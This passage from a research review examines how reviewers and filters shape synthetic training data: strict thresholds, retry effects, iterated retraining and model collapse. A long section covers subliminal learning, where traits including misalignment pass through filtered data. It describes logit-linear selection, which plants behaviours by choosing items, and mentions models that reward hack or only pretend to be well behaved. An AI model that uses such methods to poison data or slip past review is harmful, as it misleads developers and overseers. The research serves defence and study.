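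GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each chose one solution per problem that they considered correct, without running the code. Only about a third of either model's choices overlapped with what the richer tests accepted, yet students trained on those choices did about as well as students trained on the tests' selections. Many of the solutions that one reviewer rejected were evidently just as useful for training as the ones it chose.

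### When a perfect reviewer is too strict

In October 2026, Sheen and Zhou proved in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that a stricter threshold can increase a student's error even if the reviewer never misjudges. So although the tests in the experiments above were often wrong, their errors may not fully explain why strictness did harm.

In their linear regression, the student's prediction is a weighted sum of d input features. The generator learned its weights from n real examples, so the weights are slightly off. It labels m new inputs and adds random noise of typical size σ to each label, much as a language model's answers vary when they are sampled. The reviewer has the true value for each input and accepts a label if it is within δ of that value, so a smaller δ is a stricter threshold.

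The student starts from the generator's weights and relearns either all of them or only s of them. The second case resembles parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which updates a small part of a language model and leaves the rest frozen. If the noise is larger than the generator's typical error and the student relearns only some of the weights, its error follows a U-shaped curve. As the threshold tightens, the error first falls and then rises. Ignoring constant factors, the part of the error that turns upward is

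(sσ / m) × (δ + (d − s) / (nδ))

The first term in the second bracket comes from errors in the accepted labels, which shrink as δ shrinks. The second term comes from the d − s frozen weights. Their errors disturb what the other weights learn from each example, and the filter can't remove this disturbance because it checks only the label. The disturbance largely averages out over many examples, but halving δ roughly halves the number of accepted examples. The bracket is smallest when δ = √((d − s)/n), which is about 0.07 in the team's simulation with 20 weights, 10 of them frozen, and 2,000 real examples. If the student relearns every weight, d − s is 0 and the U-shape disappears.

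A strict threshold can also make the accepted examples less varied. If the noise is small compared with the generator's errors, each label is close to the generator's prediction, and the reviewer mostly accepts inputs where that prediction was already accurate. The student then trains on few of the inputs that could correct the generator's mistakes. This effect is separate from the U-shape and does more harm to a student that relearns all its weights.

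Sheen and Zhou also tried real data, in which people had rated the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. A sentence about a man playing a guitar and one about a man playing a trumpet score about 1.7. An intermediate threshold gave the lowest error whether the student relearned all 762 weights or half of them. The theory predicts that error follows a U-shape as the threshold changes only when the student relearns some of the weights, but here noisy human ratings replaced the true values, so the reviewer was no longer perfect. When the team fixed the number of accepted examples at 3,048, a tight threshold gave the lowest error.

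In that setting, a developer could offset a strict threshold by generating more candidates. That would not have worked in the programming experiments, where the datasets were already equal in size and the strict filter did harm by changing their contents.

### Filtering answers that have already passed

Developers often filter answers by length or difficulty after checking that they are correct. *OpenMMReasoner* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both filters on questions about images. The team had a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model write up to eight answers to each of about 103,000 questions. They kept the roughly 583,000 answers that passed a rule-based check and an LLM judge, and trained a 7-billion-parameter student on them.

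The student averaged 55.2 on three benchmarks. Removing very short answers reduced this to 54.2. Filtering by difficulty, estimated from how often the sampled answers were right, reduced it to 51.3. Zhang and colleagues attribute both losses to less varied answers and used neither filter in the final dataset. The filtered sets were also smaller, so having fewer examples could explain part of the loss.

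*Data-Efficient Curation for Multimodal Reasoning under Fixed Training Protocols* (2026) found the opposite. Filtering by difficulty gave the best result, and measures to preserve variety added nothing. On one dataset, the difficulty filter scored 46.4, while balancing the examples across clusters of similar content scored 45.3. The two projects don't necessarily contradict each other, because a difficulty filter can remove easy questions, hard ones or both, and each choice changes the dataset differently.

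### Keeping more of the good examples

Bashir and colleagues call their reviewer of German legal questions "strictly subtractive" because it can discard candidates but not write new kinds of question. They relied on the generator's four difficulty levels for variety. A developer who wants to restore the kinds of example that review removes can likewise generate more of them, or change the acceptance rule.

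A developer can set a separate threshold for each topic. Yu and colleagues scored instructions with a reward model, a model trained to rate responses, and found that a single cut-off shifted the mix of topics because typical scores differed by topic. They therefore built 5,000 prompts, each from two examples in the same category, generated 32 instructions from each prompt, and kept the highest-scoring one. This preserves the mix but keeps an instruction even when all 32 are poor, so a developer may still want a low minimum score.

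The rule can also depend on what the dataset already contains. The method in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) first accepts everything that passes a quality check. As the dataset nears its intended size, the method favours questions far from the average if the collection is too tightly clustered, and questions near the average if the collection is too scattered.

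Quotas can protect hard problems. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) describes a method that discards the easier cluster of problems in each source, then gives each source a share of the remaining budget proportional to e raised to the power of its average difficulty score. If two sources had average scores of 1 and 2, the harder one would get 73% of the examples.

A quota is hard to fill when the generator rarely solves the problems. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore gives harder problems more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100. If the generator solves a problem 2% of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer is 4% with two attempts and 87% with 100. But many of the accepted answers would be wrong, as with the repeated attempts that Rao and colleagues studied. A reviewer that accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones would accept about 1.8 right answers and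 4.9 wrong ones from those 100 attempts. The reviewer therefore needs a very low false accept rate when hard problems get extra attempts.

Some problems can be checked in a way that doesn't depend on the generator's success. To check an indefinite integral, for instance, software can differentiate the proposed answer and compare the result with the original function. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses an independent check of each problem and its reference answer, so a valid problem is kept even if every attempt to solve it fails. Such problems made up 4.6% of the candidate integration problems in the first round and 8.7% in the third. A majority vote among the solvers would have rejected them all.

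Developers can also recheck rejected candidates. In the *VisionFoundry* audit, Zhou and colleagues found 10 good candidates among the 40 the reviewer had rejected. *Theoria* (2026), a system for checking informal reasoning, requires each judge to list all its objections to a step. A further check overturns the rejection only if every objection is cosmetic, such as an objection to skipping an obvious line of working.

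Xu and colleagues built a small model that rechecks only the answers a rule-based checker has rejected. Gupta and Joshi report that using it in reinforcement learning added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer, but the model's false accept rate is unreported.

The rate at which a second reviewer accepts faulty candidates matters because most of them are in the rejected pile. In the first worked example, the reviewer rejects 70 good candidates and 240 faulty ones. A second reviewer with the same error rates and independent errors would recover 63 of the good ones but also accept 48 of the faulty ones, raising the share of wrong examples in the accepted set from 8.7% to 13.5%. A second reviewer that accepts half of the good ones and 2% of the faulty ones would recover 35 good examples and let in about 5 faulty ones, which would barely change that share.

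Accepting several solutions to each problem preserves unusual approaches that keeping only the best one would discard. Gureja and colleagues collected solutions from four models and trained students on one, two or five per problem. Students trained on two or five did better than those trained on one, although the solutions passed only about half of their tests on average. In *OpenMMReasoner*, the student's average score rose from 50.5 with one verified answer per question to 52.7 with two, 52.9 with four and 55.2 with eight. The questions stayed the same while the number of training examples grew, so these gains reflect both variety and quantity.

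## Can clean-looking data pass on hidden traits?

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, every accepted answer was correct, but the reasoning before the answers contained phrases that a careful reviewer could have caught. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from data in which neither people nor models can find any sign of it. Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026.

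### The owl experiment

The team started from a base model and gave one copy of it a trait, either by fine-tuning or with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation). This copy, the generator, is called the teacher in most papers on the subject. It wrote number sequences, computer code, or step-by-step solutions to math problems, all unrelated to the trait. The team filtered out anything that referred to the trait, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same base model, the student, on the rest, and tested it for the trait.

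In the best-known version, the system prompt told the generator that it loved owls, and the generator continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The filter accepted only lists in a strict numerical format, so no words could get through. After training, the students named the generator's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). Students whose generator had no favourite did so 12% of the time.

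The same method that passed on a harmless taste for owls also passed on *misalignment*, here a tendency to give harmful answers. The team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned generator's lists, but the student still became misaligned. In a version closer to an ordinary data pipeline, a generator that had become misaligned through training on insecure code wrote solutions to mathematics problems. The filter kept only solutions with a correct answer and unobjectionable reasoning, much the same two tests a reviewer of mathematics data would apply. The student again became misaligned, while students trained on the solutions of well-behaved generators did not.

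The effect depended on the generator and the student having the same base model. A generator based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano passed its traits to students based on that model, but not to students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this condition, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the generator's weights differ from the base model's by a small change δ, and let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The generator's outputs then differ from the base model's by about Jδ. A student that starts from the base model and takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference moves its weights in the direction JᵀJδ. The overlap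 between this step and δ is

δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the generator whatever the prompts are about, unless δ has no effect on the outputs. The argument no longer works if the student has different starting weights, because J is then different. It also covers only one small step, and a student can move towards the generator without moving far enough for the trait to show.

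### Why reading the examples doesn't help

Cloud and colleagues asked language models to pick out the data that carried a trait, both with plain instructions and with labelled examples in the prompt. Neither approach worked reliably, and the team found no sign of the trait when they read many examples themselves.

For example, suppose a neutral generator starts 10% of its numbers with a 7, and the owl-loving one starts 11% that way. A list of ten numbers would contain an average of 1.0 such numbers from the first generator and 1.1 from the second, so nobody could tell the two apart from a single list. Across 10,000 lists, the counts would be about 10,000 and 11,000, a difference far larger than chance would produce. Training uses all the lists, so the model can learn a pattern that is undetectable in any one of them.

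Every list is a correct answer to its prompt, so a reviewer that reads one candidate at a time has a false accept rate of zero, and the precision of the accepted set is 100%. Counting numbers across the whole dataset would help only if the developer could compare the counts with a neutral generator's output. Even then, the developer could not infer from a surplus of sevens that the hidden trait involves owls.

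The signal that carries a hidden trait appears to be spread unevenly through the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Schrodi and colleagues, who traced the signal to the tokens where the generator and the student would make different predictions. When training skipped those tokens, the effect disappeared.

### Faithful paraphrases

Few developers train on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested ordinary sentences, using a pipeline that included a reviewer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 1,000 sentences on subjects other than animals, such as how microscopes magnify things. GPT-4.1 nano, with a system prompt about its love for a certain animal, paraphrased each sentence about 15 times. GPT-4o-mini rated how faithfully each paraphrase preserved the meaning, on a scale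 from 0 to 1. The pipeline kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words connected with the animal. A second reviewer, GPT-5-mini, would have rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases.

The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these paraphrases and compared it with a student trained on paraphrases from a generator without the system prompt. The first student named dolphins as its favourite animal 19.1 percentage points more often, and eagles 11.1 points more. The increases for elephants and wolves were under 3 points, and the increase for owls could have been due to chance. Gisler and colleagues cite an increase of 48 points for owls in the original experiment, which used numbers.

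They then had the generator paraphrase sentences that contradicted its preference, such as one calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, and in the matching test its preference for eagles rose by 12.8 points. A neutral generator's paraphrases of the same dolphin sentences left the student's preference almost unchanged (34.4%, against 31.8% before training), so repeated mention of dolphins doesn't explain the increase.

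That control also shows that the hostile sentences had no noticeable effect of their own. The student was learning to paraphrase, not to give opinions about dolphins. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer can't block a trait by checking that the content contradicts it, but it doesn't show whether a hidden preference would survive training that taught the opposite preference.

### Between different models

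*Subliminal Learning Across Models*, a 2025 post by Draganov and colleagues, reports that hidden traits can pass between models that don't share a base model. The team told Google's Gemma 3 12B to answer everyday open-ended prompts very briefly and with a hidden fondness for one of five subjects: Catholicism, the United Kingdom, New York City, Joseph Stalin or Ronald Reagan. They then compared two filters. The first used about a hundred search patterns per subject to remove direct and indirect references. The second added a model judge, GPT-5-mini, and gave it help that no real reviewer would have. Its prompt named the subject, explained subliminal learning and gave examples of how Gemma hides such a preference. The judge rated every answer three times, and the team discarded any answer that scored above zero even once.

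Four student models trained on the results: Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Gemma, Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B. Before training, they almost never named the subject when asked for their favourite leader, place or religion. After about 300 training steps, all four sometimes named it, and Qwen3 14B and OLMo2 13B were about as susceptible as Gemma 3 12B. Students trained on control data without the hidden preference did not show this change.

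Adding the judge lowered the rates, most clearly for Catholicism. But part of the drop came from students choosing something related to the target instead. Students trained on the Catholic data began to favour Eastern Orthodoxy, those trained on the Stalin data often preferred Lenin, and some trained on the British data chose Ireland. The team didn't count these answers, so the measured drop overstates the judge's effect.

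Unlike the number lists, these datasets contain text that has some connection with the subject. The Catholic version of Gemma answered "Gold" when asked for a colour that expresses joy, and "A thorny crown" when asked for a metaphor about homework. The team calls these particularly overt examples. Some readers of the post argued that "subtle generalization" would be a better name for the effect. In their view, different models can learn the preference because they all associate crowns of thorns with Christianity, whereas a pattern in random numbers has a shared meaning only among models with the same origin.

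If the connection is in the text, a reviewer who reads many examples together might find it. One commenter gave Claude Opus 4.5 the first 1,000 examples of each dataset, with the overt ones removed, and the text of the post with the subjects blacked out. The model identified the United Kingdom and New York, guessed Russia for Stalin, and missed Catholicism and Reagan. When the post's authors repeated three of these tests without explaining subliminal learning, the model got only one right. Reading in bulk seems to help mainly when the reviewer already knows what kind of thing to look for.

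### When the trait belongs to the reviewer

A reviewer that only accepts or rejects writes nothing that the student sees. It does choose what the student sees, though, and Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, showed how much a choice alone can convey. Their method, *logit-linear selection*, starts from an ordinary preference dataset, in which each item consists of a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The experimenter writes a system prompt s that describes a target behaviour, and a selector model gives each item a score:

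score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

P is the probability that the selector assigns to a response. The first bracket measures how strongly the selector favours the preferred response with the system prompt, and the second measures this without it. Suppose two answers explain how to plan a household budget, and neither mentions an owl. Without the prompt, the selector assigns the preferred answer twice the probability of the other. With a prompt about loving owls, it assigns 2.2 times the probability. The score is log 2.2 − log 2, or about 0.095. According to the slides in Stanford's *Subliminal Effects* (2026), the method then adjusts the scores for length, discards the negative ones and keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The student trains on that fraction without the system prompt.

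A score of 0.095 indicates a very weak link to owls, but weak links add up if they all point the same way. If each selected item pushes the student a distance of 1, with 0.01 of that towards the target behaviour and the rest in a random direction, then after 100 items the pushes towards the behaviour total 1, while the random ones have carried the student a net distance of about 10. After 10,000 items, both distances are about 100. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture about the method, gives this adding-up as the reason inspecting single examples can mislead.

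*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026), a slide deck by one of the method's inventors, describes the experiments. The team used the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 to select the top tenth of Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants, and removed items that bore directly on the target. One student, asked about personal finance, compared large unexpected bills to an "elephant in the bushes". Other students answered in a foreign language after training only on English text, or took on the persona of a ruler bent on subjugating humanity. The same items also worked on students from other model families, so using a different base model gives no protection here either.

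Someone who filters a dataset could therefore plant a behaviour in it just by deleting items, which is a risk for anyone who receives the dataset.

The second bracket in the score subtracts the selector's normal preference between the two responses, leaving only the influence of the system prompt. Ordinary review involves no such subtraction. If a reviewer that checks legal answers against a statute also favoured owls, that preference could change its verdict only on borderline candidates. Aden-Ali and colleagues also expect selection to work less well on fine-tuning examples than on preference pairs, because fine-tuning sets are less varied and mostly push the student towards their intended behaviour.

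*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) tested a setup closer to a reviewer with a trait. A neutral copy of Qwen2.5-7B wrote five number lists per prompt, and a second copy, with a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas, chose the best and the worst. Training on these choices raised the student's preference for the judge's animal, and training with best and worst swapped lowered it. The effect was weakest for pandas. Direct preference optimization, which uses both lists, shifted the preference about six times as much for cats and five times as much for lions as fine-tuning on the chosen lists alone. An accept-or-reject pipeline fine-tunes on chosen examples, so the smaller effect is the relevant one. The team also chose the lists by subtracting a neutral judge's scores from the biased judge's, so this was again deliberate selection.

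### Transfer through a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), Kim and Choi asked whether a trait could still get through when the student received the full score, without subtracting what all judges have in common. They calculated that this common part accounts for 96–99.6% of the judges' effect in their design.

Kim and Choi trained two student models, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, with the kind of reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues analysed, which compares several attempts at the same prompt. Each attempt was a list of invented words or of numbers such as 4.37. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. To isolate the effect of the preference, Kim and Choi trained each student twice from the same start, for example once with a judge that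 preferred elephants and once with a judge that preferred tigers. They then measured how far the two versions had diverged.

The experiment covered 48 combinations of two students, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. The researchers dropped two combinations before training because too few of the student's lists followed the rules. The preference reached the student in 17 of the 48, with statistics that allow for about 5% of such findings to be false. In two combinations where the preference had transferred, the researchers removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, and the transfer disappeared, which is strong evidence that the judge's preference caused it.

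The trait passed through mundane biases in the judges. They gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and having the name in the prompt made them favor larger or smaller numbers, depending on the animal. A prompt about hating the animal produced largely the same number preference as one about loving it.

The effects were also small. A transfer of 0.035 on the researchers' scale means the relative odds of the two animal names differ by about 7% between the two students, and most detected effects were smaller. The animal that students named changed in only two cells, and the evidence for those changes was weak.

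Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any cell when the judge came from the other model family. They also detected none when they tried 8-billion-parameter judges from both families on eight of the cells where transfer had occurred. The second result is more reassuring for data pipelines because a reviewer is usually larger than the student, although a test this size could miss a weak effect.

Judges with a stated liking for rude, harsh or persuasive behaviour gave mixed results. The student had moved detectably by the end of training in 6 of 12 cells, but in 2 of those 6 it moved away from the judge's disposition. Where the students' implied choices about their own manner followed the judge, they shifted by at most about one percentage point.

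None of these experiments tests the ordinary case, in which a reviewer with a hidden trait applies written criteria to useful candidates and the student then fine-tunes on the ones the reviewer accepts. Magistrali and colleagues made a preliminary attempt with judges that write out their choices, but only on number lists. It is therefore still unknown whether normal review can pass on a reviewer's traits. The effects were small even under conditions more favourable to transfer, which suggests that transfer through normal review would usually be weak.

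### How fragile is the effect?

Nief and colleagues make the most thorough argument that hidden trait transfer is not cause for alarm. Most experiments on open-weight models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A higher rank means more additional weights. In their tests, transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at low and high ranks, and absent when they trained all the model's weights. They concluded that the effect is an artefact of the training method.

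That conclusion was too strong. With a learning rate tuned to each rank and up to a million examples instead of 10,000, the trait transfers at every rank and when training updates all the weights. We therefore can't assume that large training runs are immune.

Their finding about context is somewhat more reassuring, because the trait appeared less often when the system prompt differed from the one used in training. One Qwen student was trained with its default system prompt on numbers from a generator with a preference for wolves. It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same prompt, 19.9% with a prompt that identified it as ChatGPT, and 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. But a developer who trains and deploys a model with the same prompt does not benefit from this drop.

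A model that doesn't acquire a hidden trait under one training procedure may still acquire it under another. Nief and colleagues saw no transfer in Llama 3.1. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found that some models that showed no effect under the standard procedure acquired the trait after a small change to training, such as adding meaningless tokens to the system prompt. The data therefore carried the trait even when the standard procedure showed no effect.

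The evidence covers a narrow range of traits. Most of it concerns favourite animals, only some of which transfer well, and the Nature paper describes its own traits as simplistic. The misalignment results are the important exception. A student may also end up with a trait related to the generator's instead of the same one. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* found this with Lenin and Stalin, and *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found it with 30 colours, where a related colour sometimes gained more than the one in the generator's prompt. A test for the generator's exact trait could miss such a change.

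Transfer through number lists requires the model that writes the data and the model trained on it to share a base model, so the risk depends on where the data come from. A developer who buys text from another company's model is probably safe from this kind of transfer. But a developer who fine-tunes a model, has it write data, and trains a fresh copy of the same base on that data is repeating the setup of the original experiment.

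### Defences

The simplest defence is to use a generator from a different model family than the student. This should block traits carried by patterns that only related models can absorb, but not traits carried by weak associations in the text or by a deliberately selected subset of the data, since both kinds transferred between families. A different family also makes sense for the reviewer, given the earlier finding that models from another family catch more of a generator's errors.

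Several other defences work only if the developer knows which trait to look for. *Inoculation prompting*, for example, gives the training examples the prompt that causes the trait, so that the student associates the trait with that prompt instead of adopting it in general. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, point out that a developer who knew the trait could simply test for it.

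Data attribution, which tries to trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples, faces a similar difficulty and is not yet a dependable filter. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, gave a generator its trait with a *steering vector*, a fixed direction added to the model's internal activity. The weight changes computed from the generator's data correlated with that vector, which they consider promising for audits. But a developer looking for an unknown trait has no vector to compare with. And if the signal is spread thinly over 10,000 examples, there may be no small group of examples to remove.

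Hu and colleagues instead try to recover the generator's hidden prompt from the data. Their starting point is that, on average, no system prompt predicts the data better than the one that produced them. If s* is the true prompt and s a guess, then

average loss(s) = constant + KL(s* ‖ s)

where the KL term measures how far the model's responses under the guess differ from its responses under the true prompt, and is zero when the guess is right. Their method, SALVE, first finds 128 artificial tokens that make the data as predictable as possible when they stand in for the system prompt. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in words, building up the text sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that predict the data best.

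Given number lists generated by models with a favourite animal, SALVE identified the animal in 18 of 20 runs. The next best established method identified it in 7, and seven others in none. One recovered prompt included the phrase "a profound love for cats". SALVE also detected the target behaviour in data from logit-linear selection and in mixtures with unrelated data, as long as the mixture still changed the student model. It was less reliable when the trait came from a steering vector instead of a prompt. It also requires access to a suitable model's weights, which a developer who buys text from a closed model may not have.

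Egan and colleagues look for the trait in the student's weights. The same generator writes datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. The trait should change every copy by about the same amount, while each skill changes some copies much more than others. Suppose that in three copies the trait contributes 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and a skill contributes 2, 6 and 10. The skill's average contribution is 6 and the trait's is 1, so the average change is mostly skill. Dividing each average by its variance across the copies gives about 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out. The developer can then amplify the trait's direction in the model's weights and see which topics appear in its output, or remove that direction.

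In tests with animal preferences, the method identified the trait without labels, and removing the trait hardly affected performance on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, even when there is no trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also needs several datasets and a training run for each.

Detection works better for some hidden traits than for others. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that, in the setting tested, a detector was almost perfect for traits stored in the weights that link the model to its vocabulary. Traits that lie deeper in the network and appear only under certain conditions remain a risk, and for those the paper suggests using records of where the data came from.

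Such records let the developer identify which generator to examine. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the generator itself for unwanted traits, which is far easier than searching its output. In these experiments, a few questions about favourite animals would have exposed every generator with a preference for owls, while thousands of number lists from such generators showed no sign of it. Kim and Choi propose a similar check for judges, in which the developer gives the judge a series of named dispositions and their opposites before training, and measures whether its scores on the student's own attempts would push the student towards any of them. Both checks work only if somebody thinks of the right trait to test. Cloud and colleagues add that a model that only pretends to be well behaved may pass such tests, and they recommend evaluations that examine more than its behaviour.

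## What happens when the same reviewer is used again and again?

The precision formula describes a reviewer that sees each candidate once and has no influence on the next one. Many pipelines use the same reviewer repeatedly, by generating a new candidate after each rejection, retraining the generator on accepted candidates, or training the generator to produce candidates the reviewer will accept. In these pipelines, a reviewer that works well in a single pass can produce a much worse dataset.

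### Retrying until a candidate passes

Suppose a developer has 500 easy prompts and 500 hard ones. The generator answers 95% of the easy prompts correctly, but only 5% of the hard ones. The reviewer accepts 90% of right answers (φ = 0.90) and 20% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.20), as in the first worked example. With one try per prompt, the reviewer accepts the following:

| Prompts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share wrong |
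|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 427.5 | 500 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 5 | 1.2% |
| Hard | 500 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 22.5 | 500 × 0.95 × 0.20 = 95 | 81% |
| All | 450 | 100 | 18% |

Now suppose the pipeline keeps requesting new answers until the reviewer accepts one. For any given prompt, the chance that an accepted answer is wrong doesn't change. It is still 1.2% for easy prompts and 81% for hard ones. But every prompt now ends up in the dataset, so the 500 easy prompts contribute about 6 wrong answers and the 500 hard prompts contribute about 404. In total, 41% of the dataset is wrong.

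With one try, the reviewer rejects more than three quarters of the answers to hard prompts, which keeps most of those prompts out of the dataset. Retrying adds them back, mostly with wrong answers. With a limit of two tries, 25% of the answers in the dataset are wrong, and with a limit of five, 35% are. The second try adds about 75 right answers and 73 wrong ones, while the third adds 21 right and 56 wrong.

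Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this effect on HumanEval. They generated 200 solutions per problem, accepted the first that passed the original tests, and checked it against a much larger set of tests. A right solution earned 1 point and a wrong one incurred a fixed penalty. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit on tries was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even if computation was free. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero.

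Much like the invented prompts, most of the problems were ones a model either nearly always or rarely solved. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues classed 58% of the problems as easy and the rest as hard. The model's solutions were right 87% of the time on the easy problems and 13% of the time on the hard ones. The tests accepted every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. By the precision formula, 16% of accepted solutions would be wrong after one try and 28% with unlimited retries.

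These models are now old, but Rao and colleagues found the same rise with the number of attempts in their 2026 data on mathematics problems. Stroebl and colleagues found a steep rise for Llama 3.1 70B and a gradual one for the Code Llama models, and could not explain the difference.

A cap on retries is the simplest protection. A more precise one is to generate, say, ten answers to every prompt and count how many the reviewer accepts. In the invented example, the reviewer would accept about 8.7 of the ten for an easy prompt and 2.4 for a hard one. The developer could then send the prompts with low counts to a stricter check, which keeps some hard examples without trusting the reviewer where it is least reliable. This method requires more generation and review, and it fails when the generator repeats one wrong answer to a prompt and the reviewer always accepts it.

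### Retraining the generator on accepted data

In the second kind of repetition, developers train the next version of the generator on the accepted examples, and that version writes the next batch. Without review, this can lead to *model collapse*, a loss of quality or variety caused by repeatedly training models on model-generated data. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) cites work in which the generated text became less varied in its words, sentence structure and meaning from one generation to the next.

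Chance alone can cause some of this loss. If one text in 1,000 uses a certain rare word, a sample of 1,000 texts will lack the word 37% of the time. A model trained only on such a sample is unlikely to use the word, and the next generation can lose more words the same way.

Even a simple filter can slow the loss of diversity. *No Model Required* (2026) describes one that measures how much a text repeats earlier sequences, without using a language model. After six generations, training with this filter produced 42% more distinct three-word sequences and a 30% larger vocabulary than training without it. Filtering by a model's log-probabilities did not significantly improve diversity.

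In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues studied how a reviewer affects a model that is retrained over many rounds. Their main model is a linear regression, first fitted to a small set of real examples. In each later round, the current version labels new inputs, and random noise is added to the labels. The reviewer has its own weights, which may differ from the true ones, and accepts a label if it is close enough to the reviewer's prediction. The next version learns only from the labels accepted in that round.

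A version with a single number shows what happens. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10, and individual values vary with a standard deviation of 2. A small real sample happens to give an estimate of 8. The reviewer believes that the average is 11 and accepts values between 9 and 13. If the generator produces unlimited values around its current estimate, and the average of the accepted ones becomes the new estimate, the estimates are:

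8 → 10.2 → 10.8 → 10.9 → … → 11

The first round reduces the error from 2 to 0.2, because the reviewer rejects most of the values that are too low. Later rounds increase the error until the estimate matches the reviewer's. The final error of 1 is still smaller than the original, but a developer whose real data had given an estimate of 10.3 would have ended up with a worse one.

In statistical terms, review reduces *variance*, the error that comes from having few real examples, and adds the reviewer's *bias*, the distance between its weights and the true ones. Yi and colleagues proved that the bias wins in the long run. If D₀ is the average squared distance between the first model's weights and the reviewer's, then after k rounds

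Dₖ ≤ ρ²ᵏ D₀ + noise

where ρ is a number below 1. The first term shrinks towards zero, and so does the noise if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. A stricter reviewer speeds up the convergence but does not change where it ends. Without a reviewer, nothing pulls the model in any direction, so larger batches can limit the build-up of noise but can't correct the original error.

The result depends on the reviewer rejecting both values that are too high and those that are too low. If it rejects only one kind, the estimate drifts without limit toward the other. By analogy, a reviewer that rejects short answers but never long ones might make a generator's answers longer every round.

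### Digits and news summaries

The team then tested the theory on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The generator was a small image model trained on 500 of them. The reviewer was a separate network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and its strongest version was trained on all 60,000. In each round, the team kept the 10% of generated images of each digit that the reviewer rated most realistic and retrained the generator on them.

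Yi and colleagues measured image quality by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). After 40 rounds, the best generator reached 21.17, close to the 17.56 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without review, the images got much worse. With reviewers trained on fewer real images, quality stopped improving early or declined.

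The strongest reviewer had seen 120 times as many real images as the generator, so the improvement came from real data that reached the generator through the reviewer's choices. When the generator started with all 60,000 images, review no longer improved it but still prevented the collapse. These results are encouraging for a developer whose reviewer knows far more than the generator, but they give no reason to expect endless improvement from two models with the same knowledge.

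A second measure, which assesses how well the model accounts for real test images, improved for the first 10 to 15 rounds and then worsened, even as the images continued to look sharper. After 50 rounds it stood at about 111, compared with 92 for the model trained on all the real images (lower is better). The reviewer judged only realism, and it rejected too many of the digits that were harder to generate.

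For text, the team used the set-up from Feng and colleagues' news-summary experiment but repeated the cycle for 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model. In each round, the pipeline kept the one-eighth of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. Scores on test articles rose in the early rounds and then levelled off. With no filter, they fluctuated around the starting point.

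This experiment gives weaker support for the theory. The filter compared the model's summaries with human ones, which a reviewer of new data would not have. The test used the same word-overlap score as the filter, so it could not reveal a bias in that score. The unfiltered model also didn't collapse within 15 rounds, so the experiment shows that selection can help, but not that it prevents collapse.

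### The reviewer's preferences compound

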